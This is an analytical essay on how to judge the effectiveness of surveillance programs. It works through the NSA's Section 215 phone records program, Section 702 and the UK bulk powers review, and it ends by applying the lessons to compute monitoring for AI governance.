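In the last five cases, the search was useful because it found nothing. If a terrorism suspect abroad has not been in phone contact with anyone in the United States, investigators can concentrate on other places. Officials called this "peace of mind". According to Just Security, the Director of National Intelligence cited the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, after which the government quickly established that there was no larger plot involving New York City.

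The Board accepted that such reassurance has some value but questioned whether it could justify collecting every American's phone records, since it helps in cases where there is no threat to the United States. This is not quite fair to the program, because investigators do not know in advance which cases are harmless, and ruling out a threat is useful in the same way as a negative medical test. The Board also said less here than in the other cases about whether targeted requests could have given the same answer.

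A better objection is that finding nothing in a search is less reassuring when the database is incomplete. The President's Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies, five experts who advised Obama on surveillance reform, made this point a month before the Board reported. In *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (Clarke, Morell and colleagues, 2013), the group wrote that the program collected only a small percentage of the call records that phone companies held. Geoffrey Stone, a member of the group, said that the actual share of calls was classified but far below the 75% that officials had used in briefings to Congress. Later press reports put it at about 30%.

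Suppose that, before the search, there is a 10% chance that a foreign suspect has a contact in the United States. If the database holds every relevant call, an empty search reduces that chance to zero. If the database has only a 30% chance of including the calls that would reveal the contact, the search will miss a real contact 70% of the time. An empty search then reduces the chance only from 10% to about 7%, so it should give little peace of mind.

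At a Senate hearing in February 2014, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Medine whether partial collection would change the Board's conclusions. Medine declined to discuss the details in public but suggested that it would not, according to emptywheel's *PCLOB Chair David Medine on the 30% Claims* (2014). He was probably right about the investigations, because the Board had judged what the phone records contributed, regardless of how many there were. But low coverage weakens the case for the program when applied to the five searches that found nothing.

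But the program's defenders can also blame its poor results on low coverage, since it could not find calls it never collected. According to Just Security, Michael Morell, another member of the Review Group, seemed to favor fixing this by expanding the collection, for example to email. Stone drew the opposite lesson from what NSA officials said when the group asked why they had not added smaller phone companies. They answered "money", which suggested to him that the agency itself did not value the extra records very highly. The NSA had also already collected email metadata in bulk, and its director let that program expire in 2011 because it produced too little to justify its cost.

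### From the evidence to a recommendation

The Board adopted a rule from the commission on the September 11 attacks, that the executive branch should have to prove that a power "actually materially enhances security". The Board added that a program this intrusive needs strong evidence that it works. If the effects on privacy had been minor, it said, the existing evidence might have been enough to keep the program on the chance of future benefits. Like the courts, the Board therefore asked for more evidence where the intrusion was greater. Given the program's history, it saw little reason to expect the program to become much more valuable later.

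This was a policy judgment, separate from the Board's conclusion that Section 215 did not authorize the program. Among other reasons, the phone records had no connection to a specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and the statute lets the FBI, not the NSA, obtain records. Congress could have fixed those defects with a new law, but the Board advised against one that merely authorized the existing program. Its case for ending the program therefore did not depend on its reading of the statute.

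Three of the five members recommended ending the program. Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook dissented, and both thought the majority had undervalued it. But all five supported immediate limits, including keeping the phone records for three years instead of five and searching two hops instead of three. The NSA's general counsel had testified that the greatest value probably lay at about three years. Evidence about effectiveness helped to narrow the program without the members having to agree on whether it should exist.

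### Other reviews of the same program

The Review Group had reached a similar conclusion in December 2013. Just Security quotes the group as writing that information from the program "was not essential to preventing attacks" and that the government could readily have obtained it in time with conventional court orders. A useful program could easily fall short of being essential, but the group came much closer to finding that this one had no unique value when it added, in a footnote, that there was no instance in which the NSA could say with confidence that the outcome would have been different without the program.

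Clarke and colleagues also reported that the NSA's 288 seeds in 2012 produced twelve tips that called for further investigation by the FBI, or about one for every 24 seeds. These tips were not the twelve success stories, which came from the program's whole history. Like the counts of NSA reports from earlier years, the rate is little help in judging the program's effectiveness.

The group judged the Section 702 program favorably, which suggests that its standard was not impossible for the NSA to meet. One member called the difference in effectiveness between the two programs "night and day". But the group's evidence is harder to check than the Board's. The group produced 46 recommendations in less than four months, and it told the President in a letter that it had not attempted a detailed assessment of existing practices.

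The New America study by Cahall and colleagues started with 225 people whom the United States had charged with terrorism since September 11, 2001, all of whom had ties to al-Qaeda or similar groups or were inspired by their ideology. The researchers used court records and news coverage to find out what had prompted each investigation. Traditional methods, such as informants and tips from local communities, had prompted most of them. According to *SC Magazine*, NSA surveillance of any kind had prompted 7.5% of the investigations, and the phone metadata had played a notable role in 1.8% of the cases, or four of the 225 people. Four men were convicted in the Moalin case, so the 1.8% may represent a single investigation.

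This approach avoids relying on examples that the government picked, but it has other weaknesses. A contributor to Lawfare, a blog on national security law, called the study "fatally flawed". The study could not account for classified methods that prosecutors had kept out of court, and for 28% of the cases the public record did not show what had started the investigation. If the phone records had started a tenth of those, the share of cases they started would rise from 1.8% to about 4.6%. The study also focused on how investigations began, so it would mostly leave out the added details and the searches that found nothing, which made up most of the Board's twelve cases. The sample also excluded plots that ended abroad without an American prosecution.

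Marshall Erwin, a former counterterrorism analyst then at the Hoover Institution, published his own analysis on the same day as the New America study. *Connecting the Dots* (Erwin, 2014) argued that the program's effectiveness mattered to its legal basis as well as to the trade-off with privacy. When the FISA court approved the collection, it relied on the NSA's assertion that access to all call records was "vital" and that a bulk archive was the only effective way to keep track of terrorists who disguised their communications. If targeted requests would have worked as well, that assertion was wrong, and part of the reason for treating everyone's calls as relevant to an investigation was wrong too. Erwin knew from experience how analysts work, but as an outsider he could test only what officials had made public.

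The Board, the Review Group and New America all found that the program had little unique value, but their findings were not fully independent. The Board and the Review Group both relied on the intelligence agencies for information and considered the same 54 events. New America worked from a public record that prosecutors and officials had partly shaped. The Board's findings deserve the most weight because only the Board both read the classified files and published its reasoning case by case. Readers can therefore see that its argument is strong for Zazi and less certain for Moalin.

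## The end of the program and later reviews of similar powers

The Board published its report on January 23, 2014, and the NSA kept collecting telephone records in bulk for another 22 months. Congress banned the practice in June 2015. Events other than the Board's finding may also have contributed to the ban. By then the President had made his own decisions about the program, an appeals court had ruled on the statute, and Section 215 had reached its expiry date.

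### What ended the program

President Obama announced his decisions on January 17, six days before the report came out, but Board members had already presented their conclusions to him on January 8. He promised to end the program in its existing form and imposed two limits in the meantime. Analysts could go only two hops from a seed, and a FISA court judge had to approve each seed except in emergencies. The Board had also recommended the two-hop limit, but Obama did not adopt its reasoning about effectiveness. He said the capability was worth preserving and worried mainly about the potential for abuse when the government holds so many records. In March he proposed leaving the records with the phone companies and letting the NSA obtain them with court approval.

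A year after the report, the program was still running. When the Board checked what had become of its recommendations, it listed this one as "Not implemented (implementing legislation proposed)", as Common Dreams (2015) reported. The Intercept (2015) quoted the Board's complaint that the administration had accepted the recommendation "in principle" but was waiting for Congress to create an alternative, although the President could end the program by himself at any time. A president who thought the program nearly useless would have had little reason to wait for a replacement. (He may also have wanted Congress to share the blame if an attack followed.)

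Many legislators had made up their minds before the Board reported. In July 2013 the House rejected a proposal to cut off the program's funding by 217 votes to 205. That October Senator Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the first version of the USA FREEDOM Act. According to Free Government Information, the senators who requested the Board's review wanted an unclassified report so that Congress and the public could have a "long overdue debate". The Board produced one, and at a hearing in February 2014 Leahy welcomed it as an addition to the "growing chorus" against the program (*Statement of Senator Patrick Leahy*, 2014). His statement shows that an existing opponent found the report useful, but not that it changed anyone's mind.

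Leahy's bill stalled in November 2014, when 58 senators voted to take it up and it needed 60. The program could continue without a new law only until June 1, 2015, when Section 215 was due to expire. On May 23 a new version of the bill got 57 votes, but the Senate also rejected a short extension, and Section 215 lapsed. On June 2 the Senate passed the bill by 67 votes to 32, and Obama signed it the same day. The deadline explains the jump from 57 votes to 67 better than the Board's finding does, since senators had already had the Board's report for 16 months.

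On May 7, shortly before these last votes, the federal appeals court in New York (the Second Circuit) held in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Section 215 had never authorized the program. The government argued that all the call records were relevant to an investigation, as the statute required, because analysts would eventually need some of them and could not know in advance which ones. The judges thought this stretched "relevant" too far, since it did not tie the records to any particular investigation.

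The Board had read the statute in much the same way, but the court did not rely on the program's poor results. Under its reasoning, the program would have been unlawful even if it had foiled a dozen attacks, and Congress could have fixed the statutory problem by explicitly authorizing the program, however ineffective it was. The judges did not decide whether the program was constitutional, and they declined to stop the collection immediately because Congress was already debating it. After the new law passed, the FISA court decided that the ruling did not bind it and let the NSA resume bulk collection for a six-month transition, which ended in November 2015.

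The appeals court's ruling probably influenced Congress. The Senate majority leader, Mitch McConnell, wanted to renew Section 215 unchanged, which would have kept wording that the court had just found inadequate. The Board's finding probably hurt his case too, because opponents could answer claims that the program stopped attacks by citing the Board's review of the supporters' own examples. Both effects are inferred from the timing and the arguments. The Review Group had also published nearly the same conclusion a month before the Board did, so opponents might have been able to make much the same argument without the Board's report.

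The text of the USA FREEDOM Act is better evidence of what Congress believed. The act banned bulk collection, but it also created a new program for contact chaining, the same hop-by-hop searching from a seed. *The history and future of mass metadata surveillance*, from POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, describes this as a concession to win the support of the intelligence agencies. The Board had found that seven years of contact chaining produced very little. If most members of Congress had voted on the basis of that finding, they probably would not have written the technique into a new law.

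### The narrower replacement

Under the new program, the phone companies kept the records. When the government had a reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to international terrorism, it could ask the FISA court for an order covering that number. The companies then sent the NSA the number's call records, and the NSA used them to request the records of the number's contacts, known as the second hop. Each order lasted up to 180 days, and the companies sent new call records throughout that period.

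This was far narrower than collecting nearly everyone's records, but two hops still reach a lot of people. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites official figures showing that the number of records rose from more than 151 million in 2016 to more than 534 million in 2017. The government had 40 targets in 2017, so that is about 13 million records per target. The count includes duplicates, such as the same call reported by two companies.

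In 2020 the Board examined what the replacement had achieved. The NSA had written 15 intelligence reports using its records, and two of them gave the FBI information it did not already have. After one, agents looked into a person and took no further action. The other concerned a phone number the authorities already knew about, and it led the FBI to open a foreign intelligence investigation. The Board put the cost over three years at more than $100 million, or roughly $7 million per report and $50 million per report that told the FBI something new. Some of that money presumably went into building the system, so additional reports might have cost less. But it is still a lot to pay for one investigation, and opening an investigation does not in itself improve security.

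The data were also unreliable. Phone companies make call records for their own business purposes, and the NSA had trouble adapting them to intelligence work. In June 2018 it announced that it was deleting every call record it had received under the program since 2015, because companies had sent some records it had no authority to hold and it could not separate them from the rest. Contact chaining can multiply such errors. Suppose again that each number has 75 new contacts. If a company wrongly lists one number as a suspect's contact, the next hop brings in 75 people with no connection to the suspect. The Board credited the NSA with considerable effort to fix the problems but noted that they recurred.

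The NSA suspended the program in early 2019 because it judged that the intelligence value did not justify the cost and the problems with the data. That August, the Director of National Intelligence nevertheless asked Congress to make the legal authority for the program permanent. Congress had set the authority to expire, and it lapsed in March 2020 after a short extension, during a wider dispute over surveillance law.

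Narrowing the program did not make it effective. The 2015 reforms dealt fairly well with the complaint that the NSA was collecting the records of people who were not suspected of anything. But requiring a court order for each seed did not address the Board's other complaint, that investigators learned little from call records that they could not learn by other means. The FBI could still send its own requests to the same companies.

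The replacement program looks better when compared with the bulk program. It produced one investigation in about three years with a fraction of the data, while the bulk program could arguably claim one in seven years. This comparison suggests that the records the NSA stopped collecting had contributed almost nothing, but one case on each side is weak evidence.

Cato blames Congress for renewing the program in 2015 after two independent bodies had shown it to be a failure. This is slightly unfair, since those bodies had studied the bulk program and its replacement had no results yet. Their findings were a reason to expect little from the replacement and to check it early. The expiry date forced Congress to look at the replacement again, but by then the NSA had shut it down.

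### Section 702

By contrast, the Board's July 2014 report on Section 702, which covers foreigners abroad, found that program valuable. In about thirty of the roughly fifty counterterrorism cases the Board reviewed, Section 702 had provided the first sign of an unknown terrorist or plot. In about twenty, it had helped an existing investigation. Only about fifteen of the cases had any connection to the United States. The emails that exposed the New York subway plot came from Section 702, so the Board could compare Section 702 and the telephone metadata program on the same plot.

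Differences between the two programs make this result unsurprising. Under Section 702, analysts choose a target before they collect anything, and they can read what the target writes. Section 702 is also harder to replace. The FBI could use a subpoena instead of searching the telephone metadata database, but the usual substitute for Section 702 is an individual court order based on probable cause, which the government could not realistically get for each of the tens of thousands of foreigners it was then targeting.

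A valuable program can still include practices whose value nobody has shown. The Board, with different members, returned to Section 702 in September 2023 and again found it highly valuable. All five members wanted Congress to renew it, but they split three to two over the FBI's practice of searching the collected data for Americans' communications without a warrant. The majority wanted a court to approve these searches and said the government had offered little to justify the nearly five million the FBI ran from 2019 to 2022, most of them before 2022.

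FBI figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) show that searches for Americans' data then fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, before rising to 7,413 in 2025. If most of the earlier searches had been essential, the 95% drop should have done noticeable damage. No such damage is publicly known, which gives some support to the majority's doubts. But secrecy could hide any damage, and the FBI may have kept the searches that mattered most.

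The government's preferred statistic is that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, NPR). The figure shows heavy use, but not how much of the information the agencies could have obtained in other ways.

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, despite the favorable reviews. Collection continues under a one-year court certification from March, and as of November 18 Congress had not decided whether to renew the law through the annual defense bill. The Board lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed its three Democratic members.

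### The British review of bulk powers

In Britain, campaigners cited the Board's Section 215 report as evidence that bulk surveillance does not work. When Parliament was debating the Investigatory Powers Bill in 2016, the opposition Labour Party wanted an independent review of the bill's bulk powers. The government asked David Anderson, a barrister who was then its independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, to conduct it.

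Anderson had to assess the "operational case" for four powers, meaning whether the intelligence agencies needed them to do their work. The powers allowed the agencies to intercept communications in bulk, obtain metadata in bulk from phone and internet companies, hack devices in bulk, and hold large datasets about people who are mostly of no interest to them. He did not have to decide whether the benefits outweighed the intrusion, so a favorable answer from him would settle less than one from the Board.

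He accepted the Board's conclusion about the telephone records but did not think it applied to the British powers, because the programs were too different. The Board's mandate covers only measures against terrorism, whereas the British agencies also used bulk data against foreign spies, cyberattacks and serious crime. The Section 215 program was confined to telephone metadata, while the British powers covered much more. The Board had also found Section 702 valuable, a finding that campaigners mentioned less often.

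These are good reasons not to dismiss all four powers because of one American database. They are weaker for bulk metadata, because MI5, the domestic intelligence service, used it partly as the NSA did, to work out who was in touch with a suspect. For that power, the American result was at least a good reason to check whether the British cases were any better.

Anderson checked them with a security-cleared team made up of a technical expert, an experienced investigator and another barrister. They studied about 60 cases that the agencies supplied and questioned about 85 officials. They also read internal documents, including intelligence reports from the time of each case. This was a useful precaution, because an officer writing during an investigation has no reason to exaggerate to a future reviewer. For each power, the team asked whether another method could have produced the same result,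 and whether it would have been slower, more expensive, more dangerous or more intrusive.

Anderson found a proven operational case for three of the four powers. He concluded that bulk metadata had contributed significantly to disrupting terrorist operations and had almost certainly saved lives. Other methods sometimes existed but were often worse. The Board had found much less benefit from the American program.

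The agencies chose the cases in both countries, which weakens Anderson's conclusion more than the Board's. A poor result is stronger evidence against a program when the cases were selected in its favor, but impressive examples show only that a power can be decisive, not how often it is. The same caution applies to the Board's cases on Section 702. Anderson's cases are also harder for outsiders to check because the published versions omit identifying details, whereas the court's later findings about Moalin are public.

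The agencies had not yet used the fourth power, bulk hacking, so Anderson had no cases to study. He judged it from what they expected to do with it and from their experience of hacking individual targets. He called the case for it distinct but "not yet proven". Parliament approved it anyway, along with the other three, in November 2016.

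## Insurance, deterrence and rare events: when a lack of successes proves little

Parliament approved bulk hacking because of what the agencies expected it to do. That justification is easier to accept for an unused power than for one with a record. But two of the Board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, defended the telephone records program in much the same way after more than seven years of results. Both had been senior Justice Department officials under President George W. Bush, and each wrote a separate statement disagreeing with the recommendation to end the program.

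### The two dissents

The NSA deleted nearly all of the phone records without anyone looking at them, and Brand saw nothing wrong with that. She thought the program's main benefit was that the records would be available immediately if terrorists planned another large attack. Analysts could then search years of calls from several phone companies at once, find the plotters' contacts and drop false leads early. A count of foiled plots omits this benefit because it depends on a plot that has not happened yet.

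Officials often compared the NSA's telephone metadata program to insurance. In Just Security's *NPR Interview with Retiring NSA Deputy Director John Inglis*, Inglis said he had insured his house for 25 years without a claim for fire or major damage and did not intend to cancel. Michael Morell of the President's Review Group told senators in January 2014 that the program "only has to be successful once to be invaluable" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Hearing on the Report of the President's Review Group on Intelligence*, 2015). He conceded that it had not yet played a significant role in disrupting any attack. His colleague Geoffrey Stone agreed that past cases could not demonstrate the program's value, but thought it might one day stop a major attack that nothing else would. All five members of the group wanted to keep the capability in some form, but with the records held outside the government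 and a court order required for each search.

This argument has some merit. If large plots occur once a decade, a measure that would catch every one of them could easily have no successes after seven years. Requiring past successes would also rule out most smoke alarms, since most have never detected a real fire.

The comparison with house insurance leaves out an important difference. A homeowner has good reason to believe that the insurer will pay, because there is a contract and the insurer has paid other customers, but nobody knew whether the phone database would work when needed. Inglis's house had never burned down, but terrorists had tried to attack the United States while the program was running. The Board pointed out that the program gave no advance notice of the plot against the New York subway, the attempted bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, or the car bomb in Times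 Square in 2010.

Cook relied less on future plots. She thought the majority had, in practice, treated stopping attacks as the only benefit that mattered. She argued that a tool that helps investigators concentrate on the most dangerous people is useful and may even protect privacy, since they spend less time on everyone else. She also valued the program for confirming other intelligence and for providing "peace of mind". Brand gave an example of the last benefit at a hearing in February 2014, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2015). If officials discover a plot abroad and can establish that it has no American branch, they may not have to ground every airplane in the country.

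Yet Cook's position was closer to the majority's than the vote suggests. She agreed that the government had not shown that the program, as then designed, justified its risks to privacy, but she considered the evidence good enough for a narrower program. She therefore supported the immediate limits but not a shutdown, and she wanted the intelligence agencies to develop ways of measuring what each program adds to the others.

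In written answers after the hearing, published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senator Grassley's Questions for the Record* (2014), Cook called the majority's analysis "inherently artificial". She said the majority asked whether the program had been the only necessary tool in an investigation, which investigators often cannot say years later. Where the program had helped, she said, the majority then imagined "some counterfactual universe" in which another tool would have done the same job.

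The complaint about a sole necessary tool is somewhat unfair, because the Board had said explicitly that a program can be valuable without supplying the decisive clue. Cook is right that nobody can rerun an investigation without the phone records. But a claim that the program helped is also counterfactual, since it means investigators would have done worse without it. In most cases where the program produced leads, the Board did not have to guess what would have happened without them, because the FBI already had the same information.

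Cook also asked how much more the program could intrude on privacy than other tools if, as the majority claimed, those tools could do nearly everything it did. By her account, human analysts looked at the information of fewer than one person in a million. But even if other tools could produce nearly the same results, the program affected many more people, because no subpoena would have covered most of the callers in its database.

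### The example of September 11

The program's defenders had one detailed example of a plot that the database might have stopped, and it predated the program. From the late 1990s the NSA listened to calls to and from an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen. In early 2000 several of these calls were with a man called Khalid. He was Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the September 11 hijackers, and he was calling from San Diego. The NSA could hear the conversations but did not have his phone number, so it did not know that he was in the United States.

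Robert Mueller, then director of the FBI, told Congress in June 2013 that the program would have provided an opportunity to stop the September 11 attacks. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, said the agencies "couldn't connect the dots" because they "didn't have the dots". EFF, a digital rights group that was suing the government over the program, replied that this was untrue. Brand found the example persuasive, and Morell wrote that the program would likely have prevented the attacks.

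The Board first replied that the government already had plenty of information. By early 2000 the CIA knew about al-Mihdhar and his American visa, but it neither told the FBI nor put him on a watchlist. In San Diego he lived with a long-time FBI informant. He left the country in June 2000 and was able to return in 2001 because he was still not on any watchlist. Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism official at the time, told the senators that nobody can say how history would have gone, but he thought that if the agencies had shared what they knew, the FBI would have had more than two years to get a warrant for the right phones.

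This reply is less decisive than it looks, because agencies will fail to share information again, and a second way of finding a suspect is useful when the first fails.

The Board's other reply is stronger. The NSA knew the Yemeni safe house's number, so the government could have asked American phone companies for any calls to or from it, and the answer could have revealed the San Diego number. A database search would have started from the same number, and only after someone had decided it was suspicious. If nobody thought the calls worth pursuing, neither method would have worked. The database would have been faster, but the calls took place well over a year before the attacks.

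The example would be weak evidence even without these replies. Inglis said officials had designed the program to close the gap exposed by the al-Mihdhar case, so it is unsurprising that it would have done well there. A better test is how it did against plots its designers had not already seen.

### What three misses can show

The three attempted attacks were such plots, and the program gave no warning of any of them. How much does that prove?

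Suppose that a program has the same chance *p* of catching each plot, and that the plots are independent, so that missing one makes it neither more nor less likely to miss the next. The chance of missing *n* plots in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* misses, statisticians often look for the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

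*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. For large *n* it is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Opportunities, all missed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Approximation 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | not usable |
| 3 | 63% | not usable |
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |

Three misses are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. A program that caught 90% of plots would miss three in a row only once in a thousand times, so the misses do count against very optimistic claims. But a program that caught half of all plots would miss three in a row one time in eight, and one that caught a tenth would do so 73% of the time. Someone who thinks of the program as insurance may claim only that it catches up to a tenth of plots, and three misses are almost no evidence against that.

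The count of three misses may also be too high. The Christmas Day bomber boarded his flight in Amsterdam, and a database of American phone records had little chance of flagging someone who lived abroad. Without his case there are two misses, and the bound rises to 78%. Plots from the same few years may also have gone undetected for the same reason, for example because the plotters communicated by email. If so, the misses are not independent and provide even less information.

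Going further back does not help much. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What's the evidence mass surveillance works?* describes an internal review of Stellarwind, the warrantless program under which the bulk collection began in 2001. The review found that Stellarwind produced few useful leads up to 2004 and none afterwards. That is a poor record, but *n* counts opportunities, and several years may pass without one. By Inglis's count, only 13 of the 54 events on the government's list had any connection to the United States. The bound would fall to about 10% only after thirty misses.

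So the Board's conclusion depends on the case-by-case comparison between what the database contributed and what targeted requests could have done, because the missed attacks alone could not have supported it. The insurance argument holds only if the database's speed, its five years of records or its ability to trace contacts over several hops will one day be decisive. Investigators had already used the database in the twelve cases on the government's list, some of them urgent, and the Board saw no concrete result that had depended on any of these features. Smaller cases are a reasonable test of whether such features help, and there are more of them than major attacks.

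Twelve cases are not many either, and only four of them were urgent. Under the formula, four misses are consistent with a success rate as high as 53%. But besides counting cases, the Board could often see why the database had made no difference. Either the FBI already had the information or it had plenty of time to ask for it. The same explanation would apply to a much larger plot if the FBI could still get records from the phone companies in time.

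The insurance argument is strongest under that condition. Senator Dianne Feinstein cited Alexander's testimony that in 2009, when the NSA had to go to the FISA court, it took nine days on average to get the information. Nine days would have been fast enough for al-Mihdhar, but perhaps not for Najibullah Zazi, who reached New York three days after the NSA intercepted the last of his emails about explosives. Morell answered that if the process took nine days, the government should speed it up, and the Review Group had proposed an exception for emergencies. Feinstein herself noted that investigators had obtained information quickly under emergency powers after the Boston Marathon bombing. If delay is the problem, speeding up requests is less intrusive than keeping a database of everyone's calls.

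### Deterrence

A measure can also work by deterring the conduct it is meant to detect. If every passenger expects a ticket inspection and buys a ticket, the inspectors will catch nobody, just as they would if they never checked. A low number of detections is therefore consistent with both a perfect deterrent and a useless one.

The deterrence argument is hard to make for the Section 215 program, which was secret until June 2013, because people cannot be deterred by something they do not know about. Terrorists presumably assumed that someone was monitoring phones, and Inglis's interviewer pointed out that Osama bin Laden had ended up relying on messengers, which was a real handicap. But they were wary of surveillance in general, and would probably have been about as wary without this database.

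Deterrence leaves evidence, though usually not in the agency's own list of successes. Offenders sometimes say what stopped them, as Zazi did, although phone records played no part in his decision. The pattern of detections over time can also be evidence. A new inspection regime that deters people should catch some of them early on, before the risk becomes widely known, while a useless one will probably catch few from the start.

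Another sign is displacement, in which people move to routes or methods that the measure does not cover. Inglis said that after the Snowden disclosures the NSA lost track of some targets, who had switched services or started hiding their activity. He acknowledged that ordinary changes in technology could explain some of these losses, but thought there were too many for coincidence. If he was right, the targets cared enough about surveillance to change their behavior, but that does not show that they did less harm.

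Suppose that smugglers send 100 shipments a month through a port and 20 by other routes. After inspections begin, they send 40 through the port and 65 by other routes. Shipments through the port have dropped by 60%, but the total has fallen only from 120 to 105, or 12.5%. An evaluator who looks only at the port will greatly overstate the effect of the inspections, while someone who relies on seizures alone may miss it altogether.

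Prices can provide evidence of deterrence when nobody can count the smuggled shipments. If inspections make smuggling harder, smugglers should charge more, and the gap between the legal and the black-market price should widen. Growing demand can also raise the black-market price, so the evidence is much stronger if the quantity falls at the same time. This method can work for contraband but not for terrorist plots, which have no market price.

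Deterrence is also hard to reconcile with the secrecy that officials wanted for the program. People must know about a measure to be deterred by it, but they can exploit any gaps they know about. At the February hearing, Medine opposed publishing even the number of phone records collected, because it might reveal which records the NSA was not collecting and so point people to safer ways of communicating. That worry is reasonable for a program with large gaps, but an agency that keeps a program secret for this reason cannot also claim much credit for deterring attacks.

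### When the insurance argument holds

Without limits, these arguments could excuse any program. If no attack happens, the program may have deterred one. If an attack succeeds, the program needs more data. If another method exposes a plot, the program provided corroboration, and if a search finds nothing, it provided peace of mind. Each claim can be true in a particular case, but someone free to use all of them never has to admit that a program has failed.

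The insurance argument is reasonable when the measure has had few real opportunities to succeed and there is some other evidence that it would work. That evidence could come from smaller events of the same kind or from exercises, such as test runs of a compute monitoring system. The measure's defenders should also be able to describe a plausible event in which it would succeed and a less intrusive measure would not. Britain's untried bulk hacking power met part of this standard in 2016 because the agencies had experience hacking individual targets. The Section 215 program did worse. It had faced few large plots, but it had also added very little in smaller cases, and a targeted request could have done the same job in its defenders' best example.

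Defenders should also say in advance what would change their minds, and Brand and Inglis deserve some credit for doing this. Brand wanted the government to formally reassess the program at regular intervals, with the Board involved. When Senator Blumenthal raised the reports of 30% coverage, Brand agreed that the program would be worth less if that limit were permanent. Shortly before those reports appeared, Inglis had said that any such program needs "the whole pile" and that a third of the records would not be enough.

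## What effectiveness means for compute monitoring, and how far the telephone precedent applies

The telephone records program had a fairly clear purpose, which was to help find terrorists and their contacts, so Brand and Inglis could say what would count against it. People who want to monitor compute have several purposes in mind, and a measure that serves one well can be useless for another.

### Four aims

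The most modest aim of compute monitoring is to know what the leading developers are training. These companies are well known, so a regulator mainly needs them to report accurately and on time. Finding training that someone has deliberately hidden is much harder. Export-control officials instead want to stop chips from reaching forbidden buyers. Governments that had agreed to limit AI development would want to verify that the others were complying, which could mean doing all of this without the cooperation of the state being monitored.

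Suppose known developers carry out 20 training runs above a reporting threshold in a year and report 19. For a regulator who wants to know what the leading developers are doing, the reporting duty is 95% effective. But if another company secretly carries out one more run, the duty will not reveal it, because it relies on the company to report itself. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on compute figures supplied by the developers, and that none of them has an independent technical way to check them.

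Ansari also rated 20 monitoring and enforcement mechanisms for different uses, and found cloud companies' billing and usage records a strong fit for domestic regulation but of limited use for verifying a treaty. The treaty rating makes sense, because a state that trains models in its own data centers does not rent from a company that would keep such records.

Knowing where chips are also doesn't reveal what they are used for. An inspector who counts 30,000 chips in a hall and finds them all present does not learn what they computed last month. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats locating chips, ruling out a large training run on known chips, and confirming that a safety test used the right model as separate goals.

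A measure can achieve its immediate aim without making anyone safer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that proving a developer stayed below a compute limit does not show that the limit addresses the danger. That depends on the rule itself, so it cannot be established by monitoring.

### The chance of stopping a run

Suppose the aim is to stop a prohibited training run before it finishes. The run has to take place where the monitoring system can see it, the system has to flag it, and someone has to act on the flag in time. Let *c* be the coverage, here the chance that the run takes place inside the system. Let *d* be the chance that the system flags a run it can see, and *a* the chance that a flag leads to timely action. The chance of stopping the run is then

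*c* × *d* × *a*

With *c* = 0.9, *d* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.5, this is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, so the system would fail to stop nearly two runs in three. Raising *d* to 0.95 with better sensors would increase the result only to about 0.43, while raising *a* to 0.8 with a faster response would increase it to about 0.58. The telephone records program shows why *a* matters. The NSA sent the FBI many leads, but the Board found hardly any that changed the course of an investigation.

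Coverage (*c*) should be measured as the share of prohibited runs that happen inside the system. The share of all chips or all large runs can overstate it, unless prohibited runs happen in the same places as other runs, because people planning a prohibited run can choose where to do it. Suppose 90% of all large runs happen inside the system, but only two out of ten prohibited runs do, because the people behind the other eight sought out unmonitored chips. Then *c* is 0.2 instead of 0.9, and the chance of stopping a prohibited run falls from 0.36 to 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08.

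Baker and colleagues make a similar point about international agreements. Inspectors would have to check that declared work is what the developer claims, that known data centers are not doing undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centers. A violator has to get past only one of these checks and will choose the easiest. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations and 90% of undeclared jobs in known data centers, but find only 20% of hidden data centers, a violator would use a hidden data center and have about a 20% chance of being caught.

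A violator may accept a greater risk of detection if the safest route costs too much, an exception that Baker and colleagues mention only in a footnote. This seems important for compute, because a hidden data center is expensive and takes time to build. Monitoring that forces a violator to build one has some effect, even if nobody finds the data center. The formula leaves out this effect because it counts only the runs that someone stops.

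*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites coverage figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware through public sources. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million (78%) to the company that owned them, but it identified the facilities housing only 15% of the total.

Epoch looked only for large facilities and had no legal powers, so a government could probably do much better. But just 1% of the remaining 4.5 million chips would be 45,000 chips. If those were as fast as H100s, they would be more than enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days.

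Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as dangerous models come to need less compute, the search for hidden data centers will be the first part of any monitoring system to fail. Satellites can reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones.

Published figures for *d* are much higher, but they come from fairly easy conditions. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single Nvidia chip running 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. The method distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Ansari cites 95% accuracy for software that classifies jobs in cloud data centers, but only when the customer is not trying to disguise anything.

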